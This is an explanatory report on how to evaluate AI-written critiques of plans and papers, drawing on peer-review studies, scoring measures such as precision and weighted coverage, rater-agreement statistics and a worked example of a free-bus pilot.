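# Evaluating AI critique of plans that have no correct answer

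## What makes a critique of a plan good when no answer is correct?

A plan is a proposal for future action, such as a business venture, a public policy or a research project, that someone has to judge before it is carried out. A critique is all the objections that a critic, whether a person or an AI model, raises against the plan. Governments, research funders and investors have long relied on critiques because a weakness costs less to fix before the money is spent. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a critique in minutes.

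The pressure to use AI to critique plans is strong in some places. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, report that competitive grant applications to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share that win funding has fallen from 36% to 19%. Applicants may use generative AI to draft and edit their proposals, but reviewers may not use it to assess them. Whether reviewers should be allowed to use it depends partly on how anyone could tell whether an AI's critique is good. Unlike a teacher marking a sum, someone marking a critique of a plan has no correct answer to check it against.

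### Why a plan has no answer key

A city might propose to make its buses free for one year, as a pilot, to cut car trips into the centre. Some councillors care about traffic, while others would rather spend the money on passengers who struggle to pay the fare, and no fact about buses settles who is right. Official methods of appraisal leave that choice to politicians. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guidance on proposals that use public money, directs British officials to compare the options for achieving the decision makers' objectives. It does not supply those objectives, as the Greater London Authority points out in *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*. So the objection that free buses do little for poorer residents may be serious under one aim and irrelevant under another.

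Results also depend on events unrelated to a plan's merits, so sound plans sometimes fail and careless ones sometimes succeed. A jump in fuel prices, for example, could fill the buses in the second month, and a drivers' strike could empty them in the third.

There is also more than one sound plan. The city could halve fares, run more buses or charge cars to enter the centre, and each might work. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *PaperGym* when they trained models to write research plans. They note that a research question has many valid plans, so a model that learns to imitate one reference plan loses variety and gains little in quality.

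The last obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan. The British government's guidance, as quoted in the magazine Prospect, calls for the net value of a proposal "compared to continuing with business as usual", but the city will experience only one of the two. If the city drops fares and car trips fall by 4%, an analyst can estimate how many trips there would have been with fares in place, perhaps from a similar city nearby, but she cannot count them.

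A critic can still be right or wrong about many things. For example, anyone with the budget can check whether it contains money for extra buses. But the marker has no complete list of the plan's weaknesses that shows how much each one matters.

### The verdict and the critique

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives two arguments against judging an AI's critique only by whether its funding recommendation matches the experts'. First, expert verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Second, two reviewers can make the same recommendation but name entirely different problems.

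One adviser might tell the council to refuse the free-bus pilot because the rush-hour buses are already full, and another because nobody will count the cars beforehand. A test that scores only verdicts would give both the same mark, even though the council would have to fix different things depending on which adviser it listened to.

Reviewers of the same paper usually make different criticisms. Kim and colleagues split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms. When they paired each criticism from one human reviewer with each from another, only about 3% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. The share of a reviewer's criticisms that had at least one match in the other review was higher, but still only 25.8%. The psychologists Fiske and Fogg found much the same in 1990, in 402 reviews of 153 papers submitted to psychology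 journals. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication* reports that two independent reviews of a paper in their sample typically had no critical point in common.

The evidence suggests that reviewers mostly notice different true things rather than make things up. Fiske and Fogg coded 3,477 weaknesses. According to *The Influence of Disciplinary Background on Peer Reviewers' Evaluations*, they remarked that the criticisms all seemed appropriate and that reviewers very seldom disagreed outright about a specific issue. Thorne and colleagues found the same pattern on plans, though in a small sample. When they compared expert and AI reviewers' claims about two grant proposals, only around 2% contradicted one another. An AI criticism that no expert raised may therefore be mistaken, trivial, or something the experts overlooked, and its absence from their reviews does not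 show which.

Experts can also give the same reasons and reach different verdicts. Among 25 people in a training programme for journal reviewers, those who wanted to reject a manuscript and those who wanted major revisions cited largely the same faults. *The Influence of Disciplinary Background* infers that they weighed those faults differently. Different values may also have divided two panels described in *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, one made up only of scientists and the other including community members. Both discussed the same four grant proposals with the same scores and comments from earlier reviewers, but they characterised the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scoring decisions on all four. Habitual harshness explains little of this kind of disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026)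 analysed 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers. They consider some disagreement over debatable proposals legitimate.

A verdict, then, depends on which weaknesses a critic saw, how much each one mattered to her, and how much weakness she will accept. To evaluate a critique, one has to separate these three things.

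### Scoring a critique: the free-bus pilot

The natural unit of evaluation is the single criticism, one objection to one aspect of the plan. The two properties of a criticism that matter most are *validity*, whether the problem it describes exists in the plan, and *importance*, how much that problem, if real, affects whether the plan achieves its aim.

Researchers measure importance in different ways, under names such as significance or severity. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate it only for criticisms they had already judged correct, and the top grade went to those that would meaningfully improve the paper if addressed. Thorne and colleagues asked how much a comment would change the review score, assuming it was correct. These measures can give different results, because a flaw that nobody can fix may greatly lower a proposal's score, while pointing it out doesn't help the author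 improve the proposal.

From validity and importance follow three measures of a whole critique:

- *Precision* is the number of valid criticisms divided by the number of criticisms the critic made.
- *Coverage*, also called recall, is the number of known weaknesses the critic raised divided by the number of known weaknesses.
- *Weighted coverage* is the total weight of the weaknesses the critic raised divided by the total weight of all known weaknesses.

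Suppose the city's transport analysts know of six weaknesses in the free-bus plan and have given each a weight. Two critics, A and B, then read the plan.

| Weakness | Weight | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour buses are already full, and the plan pays for no more buses or drivers | 5 | missed | raised |
| Nobody will count car trips before the pilot starts | 3 | missed | raised |
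| Holders of annual passes get no refund | 1 | raised | missed |
| The publicity is in one language only | 1 | raised | missed |
| The passenger survey falls in the school holidays | 1 | raised | missed |
| Roadworks will close one route in launch week | 1 | raised | missed |

Critic A makes five criticisms, and four are valid. The fifth is that the plan ignores disabled passengers, but A missed an annex about them. Critic B makes four criticisms, and two are valid. The other two are that the city has no legal power to abolish fares, when it does, and that the drivers' union has not agreed to the pilot, when its signed agreement is in the file.

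| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4 of 5 = 80% | 2 of 4 = 50% |
| Coverage | 4 of 6 = 67% | 2 of 6 = 33% |
| Weighted coverage | 4 of 12 = 33% | 8 of 12 = 67% |

A's critique scores higher on precision and coverage, but a council that acted on it alone would print better leaflets and still leave commuters stranded at the bus stop. Acting on B's critique would save the pilot, though it would also take up a lawyer's afternoon and lead to an awkward call to the union. Most councils would probably accept that extra work when there are four criticisms to check, but they might stop reading if there were four hundred and half were false.

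The result depends on the weights, which somebody had to choose. The *Scoring Table for Research Grants* (2023), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, defines the severity of weaknesses in words. A minor weakness is easy to address and does not substantially lessen the project's impact, a moderate one lessens it, and a major one severely limits it. Turning these words into 1, 3 and 5 is a convention, and so is adding the numbers up. On NIH's nine-point scale, where low scores are good, a strong application with numerous minor weaknesses still earns a 4, "very good", but a single major weakness can push an application to 7. If the weights are added up as in the free-bus example, six minor weaknesses would outweigh the major one.

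A critic who gives no weights has in effect weighted every concern equally. NIH's *Writing Effective Critiques for Research Applications* (2024) instructs reviewers to mark each concern as major or minor, because readers will otherwise assume that all of them count the same. Under that assumption, weighted coverage is the same as plain coverage, and A ranks ahead of B.

What a good critique contains also depends on its reader. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) proposes four qualities that make a review comment useful to an author: actionability, grounding and specificity, verifiability, and helpfulness. Under NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025), reviewers instead write mainly for the officials and advisers who decide on funding, concentrate on what drove their assessment, and do not try to improve or redesign the project. For example, the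 comment "Your buses are full" helps an official decide whether to fund a plan, but the planner would also like to know where to hire twenty more.

### Who compiled the list, and who chose the weights?

Small changes to the answer key can reverse the result. A councillor who wants the pilot to help existing passengers might give the weight of 5 to the missing refunds, 3 to the publicity and 1 to everything else. For the same critiques, Critic A's weighted coverage would then rise to 10 of 12, or 83%, and B's would drop to 17%.

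If the analysts had never noticed the full buses, their list would have five weaknesses with a total weight of 7. A would lead B on weighted coverage by 57% to 43%, and B's best criticism would match nothing on the list. A grader who treats every unlisted criticism as false would also cut B's precision from 50% to 25%, penalizing B for finding a weakness the analysts missed.

Without a correct answer to compare against, the most direct way to evaluate critiques is to have a panel of experts grade every criticism for validity and importance. Their grades determine how much each criticism counts, though the reliability of those grades depends on how much the experts agree. The panel grades only the criticisms that some critic raised, so no critic loses points for a weakness that all of them missed.

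Researchers can also deliberately add weaknesses to a plan. Thorne and colleagues altered real engineering and computing proposals, for instance by inflating a budget or removing key staff, and checked whether AI reviewers objected. With this method, researchers know which faults they added but not which ones the proposal already had. They also have to think of the faults themselves.

An outcome check compares an earlier judgement of a plan with what later happened, so the list of the plan's flaws comes from events. However, those events show only one of the ways the plan could have turned out. The check also means little if the model had access to the outcome through its training data or a web search, a problem known as leakage.

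A grader can critique a critique without a list of the plan's weaknesses. The grader assesses whether the critique's claims and reasoning hold up, often using a rubric (a set of written criteria), but this reveals little about what the critic left out. Another approach is to have planners revise the plan in light of the critique and judges compare the two versions. The weights are then implicit in the judges' preferences. In any of these methods, a judge model, an AI that grades critiques rather than writing them, can replace human graders. This makes grading cheap, but someone then has to check the judge model.

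Wang and colleagues tried to extract an answer key from the scientific literature. For each research question, they derived ten yes-or-no criteria from the methods and experiments in a published paper and used them to grade new plans. In earlier datasets, between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria could be guessed from the question alone, so a model could earn marks by paraphrasing it. Wang and colleagues cut the share to 3.7% by taking questions and reference answers from separate parts of each paper. But each paper records one team's approach, so a sound plan that takes a different approach can still lose marks.

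### How a plan differs from a finished paper

Researchers have studied AI reviews of finished papers far more than AI critiques of plans, partly because some journals publish their reviews, while applicants and funders usually keep grant proposals confidential. The two tasks overlap, but a critic of a plan has no results to assess.

The validity of a criticism of a plan is often a matter of probability, because the plan has not yet been carried out. Results, by contrast, give a critic something to test. One AI reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues suspected that a program for simulating molecules would break down on certain inputs, so it ran the program's solver on such an input and reported the error it had predicted. A critic cannot test a plan for next year's buses this way. If the critic says that the plan pays for no extra vehicles, a grader can confirm this by reading the plan.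 But if the critic predicts that more commuters will leave their cars at home than the present buses can carry, a grader can only judge beforehand how likely that seems.

Plans also have different weaknesses from finished papers. Of the weaknesses that Fiske and Fogg collected from journal reviews, 22% concerned analyses and results and another 16% concerned interpretations and conclusions. A plan contains these only as intentions, so more than a third of what those reviewers criticised has no full counterpart in a proposal.

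When no answer is correct, reviewers assess a plan's feasibility, cost and team. Thorne and colleagues describe grant reviewers as having to judge value for money and whether a project of several years can be done at all. Reviewers also see who is applying, so an applicant's prestige can influence their judgement. NIH now organises its reviews around the importance of the research, the rigour and feasibility of the methods, and whether the investigators and their institution have the expertise and resources to carry it out. For public projects, HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) sets out strategic, economic, commercial, financial and management "cases". For the free-bus pilot, these raise questions such as whether the bus company would accept a new contract, what the lost fares would cost the city, and whether anyone has a realistic plan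 for delivering the service.

A model that catches a faulty statistical test in a paper can follow an argument closely, which will help it critique a plan's reasoning and design, but it may still miss that a transport department of six people is too small to launch a free service by March. Findings from paper reviews are least useful for judging how well a model criticizes a plan's money, staff and timing, and the most heavily weighted weakness in the free-bus plan is of this kind.

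## What do experts find when they grade AI criticisms one by one?

People who grade whole AI reviews often like them. AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, had an AI system review the papers submitted for its 2026 meeting, then surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers about the AI and human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 responses and reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues report early results from the medical journal *The BMJ* in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*. One experienced editor scored 35 reviews of five submissions, and the AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human reviews.

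An author who receives such a review still doesn't know which of its criticisms are true. An editor can rate a thorough-looking review highly without noticing that one of its criticisms misreads a table. To catch such errors, someone who knows the subject has to check each criticism against the document. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to do this for 2,960 criticisms of their 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

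### How the scientists graded

A paper qualified only if the journal had published its reviews, the version sent to reviewers was publicly available, and one of the scientists worked in the same subfield. The human critiques were the official first-round reports, from up to three reviewers per paper. Kim and colleagues divided these by hand into individual criticisms, following the reviewers' bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks.

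How a review is divided into separate criticisms can change its grade, because a paragraph with two sound complaints and one false one may count as a single incorrect criticism. Graders who divide a review differently will also disagree for reasons unrelated to its quality. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, addresses this disagreement by dividing each review in advance and giving its human and AI graders the same pieces.

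The AI critics were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google. Each worked as an agent that could open the paper's files, run its code and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites so that no model could look up the published version or the reviews. In the prompt, they asked for at most five criticisms, the most significant first, and allowed none if the paper had no significant problem. They required quotations as evidence for each criticism and warned that experts would check the claims. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms. The human reviews, which had no limit, averaged 8.8, and one had 72.

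For each criticism, the scientists answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Raters were to answer no if they had even a slight doubt.
2. If so, is it significant? The top grade went to insightful points that would help improve the paper, the middle grade to things like typos, and the bottom grade to remarks that the reviewer should have left out.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the evidence support it?

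The experts stop grading a criticism once it fails a question. In the free-bus example, the claim that the city has no legal power to abolish fares would fail the first question, so the experts would not have to decide how much it would matter if it were true. This saves time, but it treats all false criticisms as equally bad, even though the council might need an afternoon with a lawyer to rule out one and a clerk could dismiss another in a minute.

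The grading took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per rating. A second scientist graded the criticisms of 27 papers, which brought the total to 3,868 ratings. Two raters agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time, so the significance results deserve less confidence.

### Less often correct, more often important

After grading the criticisms of a paper, each scientist picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers. The table compares these two reviewers with the three models. Scientists graded significance from 0 to 2. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

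| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen for the top-rated human. But all three models scored higher than both humans on significance. On the combined test, GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), while the other two models' leads could be. The top-rated human is a demanding benchmark because it is the best of up to three specialists, chosen with hindsight.

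The same scientists were less impressed by the AI reviews when judging each one as a whole. They rated GPT-5.2's review as good as or better than the top-rated human's in 48.6% of assessments, but rated the other two models' reviews that highly in only about 30%.

One likely reason is that the models were prompted to leave out minor points, while human reviewers usually report typos too. Of the top-rated humans' correct criticisms, 16% received the lowest grade for significance, compared with 8% of GPT-5.2's. The top-rated humans still made more criticisms that passed all three tests, 544 compared with GPT-5.2's 259 on almost the same set of papers. An author would therefore get about twice as many worthwhile criticisms from the human, but would also have to read about three times as many that failed.

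Kim and colleagues think the limit of five put the models at a disadvantage, but it may also have helped them by keeping out their weaker points. Models write a great deal without such a limit. On papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *GoodPoint* (2026) counted about 21 points of feedback per paper from GPT-5.2 and fewer than six from human reviewers. But writing more need not lower the quality. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4, it made about twice as many criticisms per paper, and the share that an AI grader passed stayed near 95%. The instruction to report only significant problems may matter more than the number allowed.

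### AI reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues found that 21% of pairs matched when they paired criticisms from two different AI models, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. They had 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge the matches and adjusted the results for its estimated errors.

The gap is partly due to the AI reviews listing fewer criticisms. If two reviewers share exactly one criticism, 1 in 16 of the possible pairs of criticisms matches when each reviewer made four, but only 1 in 81 when each made nine. Multiplying each match rate by the average number of criticisms per review roughly corrects for this and shrinks the gap from sixfold to about threefold. The models also had identical instructions and tools, whereas journal editors often choose reviewers for their different expertise. Some of the remaining overlap may therefore come from the set-up, and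 giving each model a different job might reduce it.

A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a similar result from an earlier, large study of GPT-4, a much older model. GPT-4's comments overlapped with human reviewers' points by 31% for *Nature* journals and 39% for ICLR, comparable to the overlap between two humans.

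Several AI reviewers together can still miss many of the criticisms humans make. The three models in the study by Kim and colleagues collectively commented on the same part of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. Similarly, two critics of the free-bus plan could both object to the passenger survey, one because it falls in the school holidays and the other because it leaves out people who drive. A council that asked three models for critiques would probably hear several times about most of the parts of its plan that human critics would object to, but miss about half of their objections to those parts.

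*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers criticise a paper's novelty more heavily than AI reviewers do, while Google's Gemini models concentrate on its methods. If the same holds for plans, an AI critic may focus on how a project will work and give too little attention to whether anyone needs it.

The models also found problems that human reviewers missed. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review, though the uncertainty range is wide (16% to 35%). The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms correct, nearly the same share as for the matched ones. Of the correct criticisms, they gave the top grade for significance to 57.6% of the unmatched ones and 63.5% of the matched ones.

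Just under half of the unmatched criticisms passed all three tests. These were about one in eight of all the criticisms the models wrote. An answer key made from the human reviews would have included none of them, which is the strongest argument for paying experts to grade each criticism on its merits.

### What the scientists complained about

The raters could add comments in their own words, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 that described an AI weakness into 16 types. Five types account for nearly three quarters of the complaints.

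The experts' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what is normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who graded this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it. In a related group of 46 comments, experts described the AI's demands as too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

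In 37 comments, raters pointed out that the AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper devotes an equation and several lines to correcting it. Critic A made the same sort of mistake in the free-bus example by missing the annex on disabled passengers. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' limited working memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier material and loses details.

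In another 28 comments, experts complained that the three AI reviews repeated one another, and in 24 they said the reviews were vague, were wordy or recommended nothing concrete. In nine, they objected that the AI had cited evidence published after the manuscript, which the researchers could not have known about.

Comments were optional, so these counts cover only the errors that raters chose to write down, and the true frequency of each error may differ. Some errors are also easier for users to catch than others. Anyone with the document can check whether an annex the AI called absent is there, but recognising that a demand is unreasonable requires knowledge of the field.

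Raters also left 132 comments on strengths. The largest group, 45 comments, praised the models' scrutiny of statistics and methods. Another 28 praised their reading of the submitted computer code. One scientist admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. Another 15 praised the models for spotting contradictions between sections of a paper.

### Do these results apply to plans?

All 82 papers eventually appeared in a *Nature*-family journal, so any flaws they had did not prevent publication. Plans vary more widely in quality, and some should be abandoned. This sample therefore cannot show whether a critic that suggests good improvements to a strong paper would also recognise a hopeless plan.

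Leakage could also have helped the models, because their training data may have included some of the papers or even their reviews. The papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, and the AI reviews date from about December 2025. Blocking websites stops a model from looking up a published paper, but it does not remove what the model learned in training. Models would not have this help when critiquing a plan that nobody has carried out.

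The format probably influenced the evidence scores. The models had to support every criticism with quotations, while the human reviewers were writing for editors and authors who already had the manuscript. The quotation requirement may partly explain GPT-5.2's lead on evidence, and a council could just as easily give its human advisers the same requirement.

The raters could also often tell which criticisms came from a machine. AI criticisms had headings such as "Claim" and "Evidence", while human ones were written as ordinary paragraphs, and the questionnaire mentioned "AI Reviewer 1". Scientists might have graded the AI criticisms lower if they distrusted AI, or higher if they were enthusiastic about it. Without a blind comparison, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

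The ranking of models against people is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare when criticizing plans. The types of error are more likely to carry over. A model may overlook annexes in a long business case or not know a transport department's customs. Among the strengths, checking for contradictions should be useful, for example when a budget pays for ten drivers and the timetable needs thirty, but reading computer code will rarely help.

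### Listing the points first

Experts can also decide in advance which points a good critique should raise, and each critique can then be graded on how many of those points it contains. Making the list takes the most work, but experts only have to do it once, and the same list can be used to grade any number of critics.

In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025) applied this design to research ideas, which are much closer to plans than finished papers are. They could not find enough ideas written before the research was done, so they started from papers on AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology with public reviews. A language model rewrote each paper as a proposal, with a problem, methods and planned experiments but no results. It then extracted the points about the idea itself from the reviews and labelled each as a strength or weakness and as major or minor.

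Six experts checked and corrected the output. The resulting dataset, ScholarIdeas, has 117 ideas and 1,076 points. For example, a major weakness of a proposed brain-imaging study of attention is that it has no neutral condition to serve as a baseline. A minor weakness is that the proposal doesn't fully explain how the researchers will choose which parts of the brain scan to analyse.

Moussa and colleagues used the dataset to test ScholarEval, their own AI system for evaluating ideas. It breaks an idea into its methods and claimed contributions, searches for earlier papers on each, and writes an assessment based on what it finds. To measure coverage, a judge model scored how well each assessment expressed every point on the list, from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (clearly expressed). A 3 meant that the assessment expressed the point partially but missed key aspects.

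The best version of ScholarEval, which uses Claude 4 Sonnet, averaged 2.77. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 2.18 on its own, and OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial system that searches the web and writes reports, averaged 2.28. Structured literature search evidently helps, but even the best average is below "partially".

The averages also combine strengths and weaknesses, and the systems scored much higher on strengths. The best version of ScholarEval scored 3.65 on strengths and 2.56 on weaknesses. Another version, built on GPT-4.1, scored 4.16 and 2.40. A system can therefore raise its overall coverage score by praising what the reviewers praised, which does little to help someone find what is wrong with a plan.

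The best version scored 2.93 on points labelled major and 2.51 on minor ones. However, major points include major strengths, and Moussa and colleagues do not report a separate score for major weaknesses. That score would come closest to measuring the weighted coverage a planner needs.

Some of the design's limits come from the reviewers' list of weaknesses. The reviewers had read the finished papers, so knowing the results may have shaped which weaknesses in the idea they noticed, even though the rewritten proposals omit the results. Moussa and colleagues also kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed, which makes the answer key cleaner but excludes the contested ideas where a planner most needs advice. Coverage also doesn't penalize false criticisms, so a critic could raise its score by making every objection it can think of, and a planner would have to sort through them.

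Moussa and colleagues therefore also asked 18 researchers to write down their own ideas, which could be untried, and rate feedback from either ScholarEval or OpenAI Deep Research without knowing which system had produced it. Across 46 evaluations, ScholarEval scored higher on every measure, including whether the feedback focused on what mattered most (7.5 against 6.5) and whether its suggestions would improve the idea (7.3 against 6.1). The researchers did no better than chance when asked to guess which system they had used, so the blinding seems to have worked. But they were grading criticism of their own ideas, and someone who has overlooked a weakness in a plan may also be slow to accept that it is there.

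### When ratings agree but criticisms differ

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations. For *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 57 of these papers to six AI models, along with the rubric and guidelines that the human evaluators had used. Human and AI evaluators rated each paper on seven criteria, stated how uncertain each rating was, and wrote a critique. The models received only the paper and a single prompt, with no web search and no second attempt.

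GPT-5 Pro, the best model, agreed with a human evaluator about how the papers ranked on overall quality at least as closely as two human evaluators agreed with each other. The models' written critiques were less consistent. On some papers a model raised nearly all of the concerns that the human experts shared, and on others it missed key ones. The models also avoided very high and very low ratings, so a policymaker trying to pick out the worst proposals could find the ratings bunched in the middle.

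Klotzbücher and colleagues treat the human evaluations as good but noisy evidence of a paper's quality, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Their comparison covers subjects closer to public policy than physics or biology are, and it uses working papers, which journals have not yet screened.

### Criticisms of real plans

For plans not yet carried out, expert grading exists only on a small scale. Thorne and colleagues had expert reviews for only two of their grant proposals, and for confidentiality reasons, the experts who graded individual claims worked section by section. *Exposía* (2026) provides a rubric for grading feedback on research project proposals in academic writing instruction. It gives points for clear, specific and actionable feedback, and deducts one if the feedback contradicts itself. These qualities are useful, but clear, specific and consistent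 feedback can still concern something trivial.

*AlphaEval* (2026) tested AI agents on business plans by having them coach startup founders for investor pitches. All the models produced tidy lists of strengths, weaknesses and recommendations, but failed to refer to the specific data in the pitch. A typical criticism was that the founder's claims about market size needed better support. A useful one would have pointed out that one slide put the market at $2 billion while the calculation on another implied $800 million. When the models did cite numbers, they sometimes confused registered users with active ones. They also took investors' questions too literally. No model reliably recognized that an investor who asks about the team's background may really want to know whether the founders suit the market.

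This seems to conflict with the praise that scientists gave AI reviewers for spotting contradictions in papers. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because the prompt in the *Nature*-family study required exact quotations for every criticism. A model that has to quote two slides is more likely to detect that their figures don't match. A founder who asks a chatbot to criticize her pitch might get better criticism by adding the same requirement, though neither study tested this.

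## How far can an expert panel's judgement be trusted?

A different group of experts might have graded the same criticisms differently. To measure this, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist grade 908 of the criticisms in their study of *Nature*-family papers. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. This is only slightly above the 82% agreement expected if each had independently labelled a random 90% of the criticisms correct.

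Researchers calculate *rater agreement*, which is how far independent graders give the same grade beyond what chance would produce. Kim and colleagues used two standard statistics and got 0.28 for Cohen's kappa but 0.82 for Gwet's AC1. Both statistics equal 1 when raters always agree. A common scale labels 0.28 "fair" agreement and 0.82 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who devised the scale, acknowledged that its cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

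### Why kappa and AC1 disagree

Both statistics use the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, let p₁ be the share of criticisms that the first rater calls correct, p₂ the second rater's share, and p the average of the two.

- For kappa, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).
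- For AC1, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p).

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if they answered at random but called as many criticisms correct as they really did. It rises towards 1 when the raters give nearly every criticism the same answer. AC1's estimate falls towards 0 in that situation and can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains.

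The published results fit a case in which each scientist called 88.9% of the criticisms correct:

| | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803 | 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197 |
| Agreement beyond chance | (0.858 − 0.803) ÷ (1 − 0.803) = 0.28 | (0.858 − 0.197) ÷ (1 − 0.197) = 0.82 |

Statisticians disagree about which estimate of chance agreement is better. Gwet, who devised AC1, objects that kappa treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it randomly. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports this objection and a reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who think high reliability is very difficult to achieve on any measure when the things being rated are much alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is derived from a model of how raters would behave, not observed directly. AC1 therefore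 measures something different from kappa and is not a corrected version of it.

One expert's acceptance of a criticism is a fairly safe guide to what a second expert would think, but a rejection is not. The figures above imply that when one scientist accepted a criticism, the other accepted it about 92% of the time. When one rejected a criticism as incorrect, the other rejected it only about 36% of the time.

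Rejections of AI criticisms were more dependable than rejections of human ones. Raw agreement on correctness was similar for human (84.7%) and AI (87.6%) criticisms, but kappa was 0.12 for the human criticisms and 0.47 for the AI ones. By the same calculation, a second scientist would have confirmed about one in five rejections of human criticisms and just over half of those of AI criticisms. The models' mistakes may have been easier to recognise, for example when a model listed as missing something that was in the paper.

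Disputes over correctness also take little work to follow up. The two scientists disagreed on about 129 of the 908 criticisms, and a third expert could check those against the document without regrading the rest.

### Experts agree least about importance

A criticism's significance is harder to settle by looking something up than its correctness. The scientists gave the same significance grade to only 59.9% of the 743 criticisms that reached this question, so a second expert would have graded about two in five differently. The three-level scale also left more room for disagreement than the two levels used for correctness. AC1 was 0.44, about half its value for correctness. Kappa was 0.31, slightly higher than for correctness, because the scientists spread their significance grades more evenly, which lowered chance agreement.

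A single disagreement of this kind can change which critic wins. In the free-bus example, Critic B led on weighted coverage because it identified the full rush-hour buses, a problem with a weight of 5. If another analyst considered this problem minor and gave it a weight of 1, both critics would score 50%.

Kim and colleagues held no training or calibration session before the grading, so some of the disagreement may come from scientists interpreting the three levels differently. Worked examples of each level might help. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend that grant funders use such examples and clearer criteria, but expect only modest gains. They cite a Cochrane systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

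Training reviewers may achieve little, because differences in how harsh they usually are explained little of the disagreement in the data. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, and a funder cannot correct for that by knowing which reviewers are strict.

### Would a second panel decide the same?

The NeurIPS experiments tested whole panels by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2021, neither committee knew that the other existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees made opposite decisions on 23.0% of the 882 papers. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. In 2014, with 166 papers, the figures were 25.9% and 37.5%. In both years, the committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have if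 they had decided at random.

The committees disagreed on 23% of submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The second figure is higher because it covers only accepted papers, and most submissions are rejected. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

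For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. So even if all five advisers on a council agree, five others might reach the opposite conclusion.

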